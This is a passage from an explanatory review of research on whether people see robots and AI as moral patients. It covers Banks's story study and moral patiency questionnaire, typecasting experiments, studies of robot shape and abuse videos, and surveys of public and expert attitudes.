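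Afterwards, 54% of the children said that it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. Kahn and colleagues counted an answer as a moral judgement only if the child also said that it would be wrong in a country where people did this all the time, and gave a reason based on fairness or on Robovie's well-being. Only 31% did so for Robovie, compared with 74% for a person.

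These percentages can't be applied to Banks's adults, because they come from children who had just heard a robot beg. But the children could have said that the closet was fine, and many did. Their answers also distinguish between objections that Banks deliberately separated in her prompts. Only 14% said that a person could not own Robovie, so most of the children who objected to the closet did not rule out owning the robot.

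## What later studies confirmed and corrected

### From stories to a questionnaire

Kahn and colleagues could report how many children objected to the closet because they had asked every child the same questions. Banks's stories can't provide figures like that, but a questionnaire she published with Bowman in 2023 can. It has 18 statements about a robot, three for each of the six moral foundations. The HRI Scale Database, an online collection of questionnaires about robots, lists them all in its entry *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)*.

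Many of the questionnaire's statements resemble themes from the 2021 study. "This robot should be engaged in conversation" corresponds to "Engage", the most common theme in the care stories. "This robot should have advocates for equal rights" corresponds to "Elevate", which includes the human who petitions for laws to protect robots. "This robot should only be allowed to consume wholesome information" corresponds to "Curate". With the questionnaire, researchers can ask every respondent about an idea that only a few writers came up with, and respondents can reject it.

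The wording also changed what Banks was measuring. In 2021, a robot counted as a perceived moral patient if someone believed it could benefit or suffer at the hands of others. The 18 statements are about what a robot should receive, and Banks and Bowman accordingly define moral patiency as the extent to which robots "warrant moral consideration". A person can hold either belief without the other. Someone might think a robot suffers when people insult it but still reject equal rights for it, as most people do for pigs. Someone else might agree that a robot should be obeyed because it is usually right, as a navigation app is, without thinking the robot benefits from being obeyed.

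The newer definition is closer to the idea of wronging a robot, since it requires more than the belief that a thing can be damaged. But it doesn't specify whose interests are at stake. For example, a parent could want a robot to take in only wholesome information so that it won't swear at the children.

All 18 statements describe good treatment, and none mentions hitting, insulting or dismantling the robot, although physical attack was the most frequent theme in the whole 2021 study. A person could therefore reject every statement and still think it wrong to kick the robot. This would be a serious gap if people had stronger views about cruelty to robots than about kindness to them, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow suggested in 2021. He argued that viciousness towards a robot is real viciousness, but he did not have the same intuition about virtue. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*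 (2026) tested whether people condemn bad treatment of robots more than they praise comparable good treatment, and did not confirm that they do. This mildly eases the concern about the statements, although judging a person's character is not the same as judging what a robot is owed.

Some of the statements also conflict. It's hard to see how one robot could have "free reign", in the words of a liberty statement, and also be allowed only wholesome information. A respondent who thinks of robots as independent adults should score high on liberty and low on purity, and one who thinks of them as children should do the opposite. Both take the robot seriously, but a single total would make them seem to care only moderately, so the six scores are more informative separately.

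By the HRI Scale Database's count, Banks and Bowman met 12 of its 13 guidelines for building a questionnaire, including tests of reliability and validity. They missed the guideline on reporting how strongly each statement is associated with the others in its group. Meeting the other 12 is a good sign that the answers are consistent with one another, but it can't show that a person who agrees with the statements believes a robot can be wronged.

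*Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots*, a 2019 paper by other researchers, introduced a scale for whether people think a robot counts morally and should be cared for and protected. In an online survey of 200 people, scores on the scale predicted how prosocially people intended to behave. The scale covers fewer kinds of treatment than Banks and Bowman's, but it comes closer to measuring views on moral standing directly. Banks and Bowman have six groups of statements because they kept the six foundations Banks had used in her prompts. In doing so, they also kept her assumption that ideas about robots divide up in the same way as ideas about people.

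### Agents that are also patients

Banks had relied on moral typecasting in 2021, and in a 2022 conference paper she, Koban and Haggadone tested whether it applies to robots. Participants in an online experiment reacted to a robot that humans were treating morally or immorally. Typecasting predicts that people who see the robot as more of an agent will see it as less of a patient. Instead, the two perceptions rose together, whether the treatment was good or bad, and under all six moral foundations. People who saw the robot as more of a patient also trusted it more.

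The evidence on whether typecasting applies to robots is mixed. Banks cites a 2017 study by Tanibe and colleagues in which it did seem to apply, but those participants had only read about the robots. She gives more weight to the newer result because people saw an actual robot, though only on video.

Her 2024 experiments complicate the matter further, because ratings of Ray's mind, morality, capacity for pain and trustworthiness rose and fell together when people watched the robot on video. In the first experiment, the correlations between pairs of ratings ranged from weak (0.17) to moderate (0.51). In the second, 400 people watched either the robot or a woman who said nearly the same things in the same stiff manner. The correlations were positive for both, and slightly stronger for the woman (0.35 to 0.73) than for the robot (0.24 to 0.62), even though typecasting is a theory about how people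 see other people and should have applied to her.

One explanation is that some participants give high ratings to whatever they are shown. Another is that typecasting describes the roles people assign within an event, and nobody in these videos acted on anyone else. A viewer can think a woman is capable of both morality and pain and still see her only as the victim when somebody hits her. The second explanation doesn't reconcile the theory with the results of the experiment with Koban and Haggadone, where humans did act on the robot, but the first might.

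Banks noticed that several students who met Ray in person rated it very low for pain but high for mind or morality. That looks more like typecasting, but the group was very small.

Larger studies of AI in general agree with the video experiments. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, 975 US adults rated a range of AIs and tended to show more moral concern for those they thought better able to plan and control themselves. The perceived capacity for pain and pleasure mattered more than twice as much. The robot puppy Jennie was a striking exception, ranking last among the AIs for planning and self-control but first for moral concern. People may well see a puppy in much the way typecasting predicts they see a baby.

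Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, went beyond correlations with four experiments. They described an AI to a total of 2,702 participants as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient raised moral consideration the most, but describing it as autonomous raised it too. An autonomous AI can't necessarily do right or wrong, so this isn't a direct test of typecasting, but the result goes against the expectation that an AI would lose sympathy by acting for itself.

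This weakens the reasoning behind the 2021 study more than it weakens the stories. Banks used typecasting to justify inferring Ray's role from the human's. But if people can see a robot as both agent and patient at once, what Ray does in a story also matters. If Ray argues with the person kicking it, for example, Banks would have classified only the kick, even though the argument might be the clearest sign that the writer thinks Ray is being wronged.

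The stories don't depend on typecasting being true. A participant who wrote about a human asking Ray's permission still imagined a robot whose permission matters. The stories also fit the later finding rather well. Under "Affirm", some humans offered to help but let Ray decide what kind of help it wanted. Under "Objectify" and "Delete", humans mistreated Ray by denying that it had any autonomy. These writers treated Ray's ability to act as something a human could respect or violate, so being an agent gave Ray more ways to be treated well or badly as a patient.

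### The shape of the robot

In 2021, Banks pooled the stories about her three robots and left comparing the robots for later. In 2025, she compared how often each of the 36 themes appeared in the stories about each robot and found only two differences, both in the liberty stories. "Cede" was linked to the spider-shaped robot. "Construct", or building freedom into the robot, was most likely with the humanlike one. She suggests that people may want to pass on a state they value to a machine that resembles them.

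Neither exception is strong evidence that a robot's shape affects what people imagine. With 36 themes to compare and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about two differences would be expected by chance even if shape had no effect, unless the analyst corrected for the number of tests. The lack of other differences is also limited evidence that shape has no effect. Each prompt had fewer than 40 stories per robot, so a theme could appear in 30% of the stories about one robot and 50% of those about another without the difference being statistically significant. The comparison rules out very large effects of shape, but not moderate ones.

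Estrella, a student whom Banks mentored, did find that the same stories differed by robot, with people "breaking" one and "knocking" another over. She used software to find recurring topics and frequent words, then read the words in context. In the stories about one robot, its fate seemed to her to depend on whether a human chose to show mercy. Those about another drew on common ideas about robots, such as that they will take people's jobs. In those about the third, the attackers were often teenagers, whom the writers described as immature. Her poster gives no statistical tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

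The two results are compatible. Breaking Ray and knocking it over both belong to the theme "Attack (physical)", so a difference in vocabulary can disappear once a researcher sorts the stories into themes. Broad themes are useful for finding out whether people think of the same kinds of treatment for every robot, but poor for finding out whether they picture one robot as more fragile or pitiable than another.

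The robot's shape made a clearer difference when people watched a robot being abused. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three 35-second videos from the internet. In one, somebody broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a simple two-legged robot until it fell. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot. The researchers asked viewers how they felt and recorded their facial expressions with webcams.

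| | Spider-like | Two-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human it seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger viewers reported | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt viewers reported | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers were angrier about the humanoid and the other two-legged robot than about the spider-like one, although the spider-like one suffered the worst damage. The non-humanoid two-legged robot, which viewers found the eeriest, drew by far the most expressions of anger, so concern did not simply increase with likeness to humans. Yang and colleagues also say that both two-legged and humanoid robots made people feel guiltier than the spider-like one did, but in their own comparison the difference for the humanoid falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

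*Whether We Care, How We Reason* has the same number of participants, average age and average anger, so it almost certainly describes the same experiment. It adds an analysis of moral foundations but does not independently confirm that shape matters.

The experiment also subjected each robot to a different kind of abuse, so nobody can tell how much of the anger was due to the robot's shape and how much to what people did to it. Several viewers thought the leg-breaking was a test of whether the spider-like robot could adapt, a mistake they would have been less likely to make about taunting. Banks's study avoided this problem because its three robots differed only in appearance.

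Shape might matter more in a video than in a story because the viewer sees the robot stumble, and a body that stumbles like a person's may provoke a reaction before the viewer has thought about what the robot is. Banks's participants saw a robot introduce itself and then invented the mistreatment themselves. All three robots had told them about looking for interesting things, and that speech may have shaped the stories more than their body shapes did. Banks also recorded which kinds of treatment people came up with, while Yang and colleagues recorded how strongly people felt about one kind. So people could agree that kicking is a way to mistreat any robot and still mind it more when the robot has two legs.

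### Asking people outright

Viewers of the abuse videos could also say that nothing wrong had happened, an answer Banks had excluded from her themes. When asked what went through their mind as the spider-like robot lost its legs, one person replied, "Nothing, its a robot." Another called the treatment morally acceptable but added, "I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain."

*Whether We Care, How We Reason* divides the viewers by whether they put relatively more weight on care and fairness, or on loyalty, authority and purity. Among the 68 people in the second group who saw one of the more humanlike robots, about 40% supported some form of legal protection for robots and 60% opposed it. Many of them objected to the abuse because of what it implied about the abuser. "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" one asked. As in Kant's argument about the dog, a person can wholeheartedly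 condemn the kick on these grounds without believing that it wrongs the robot.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* has the most useful figures on how much concern people have overall. Its participants were representative of US adults by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw 13 entities, drawn at random from 14 AIs and 12 other entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. Participants rated how morally wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much it deserves moral concern, and the two answers were averaged into a moral patiency score from 0 to 100.

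An adult human scored 95 and a rock 12. The AIs ranged from 18 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which did not differ significantly from a computer hard drive, to 36 for Jennie, a robot puppy designed for company. Sophia, a humanoid robot that holds simple conversations, was close behind Jennie. People showed about twice as much concern for Jennie as for the Roomba, but even Jennie scored low compared with animals, below an ant.

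People reported more moral concern for these machines than belief that they could feel. Jennie scored only 17 for the capacity to feel pain and pleasure, and the Roomba scored 5. Some of the extra concern is probably for people rather than the machine. Participants gave a self-driving Tesla more moral concern than ChatGPT, though they did not think it significantly more capable of feeling. A car is expensive and carries passengers, so there are reasons not to harm it even if a car can't be wronged. The question of how wrong it would be to harm something doesn't separate its interests from its owner's, and Ray's warranty raised the same problem.

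In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), participants compared pairs of AIs that differed in 11 features, and each feature increased the moral consideration they gave. Such comparisons are good for showing which AI people favour, but a person can prefer one AI to another while caring very little about either.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tried to separate whether AIs have feelings from what people would owe them if they did. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults. The median member of the public put the chance that some AI already had subjective experience at 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The median researcher's estimates were 1%, 25% and 70%. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and opinions may have changed too.

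The respondents then considered an AI that they were confident had subjective experience. More agreed than disagreed that people should respect it and care for it like a pet, and that the law should protect it. They were least willing to grant it autonomy or civil rights such as citizenship and the vote. They were much less supportive of protecting it than of protecting animals or the environment, and about as supportive of protecting it as of protecting businesses.

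Of the US adults, 49% agreed that such an AI should have rights that suit a machine, such as maintenance, updates and access to energy, compared with 35% of the researchers. The participant who imagined a human unplugging Ray from a free power outlet was therefore describing an unfairness that many people would recognise, at least if the robot could feel. Dreksler and colleagues found both groups largely divided on whether to protect the welfare of such systems for their own sake.
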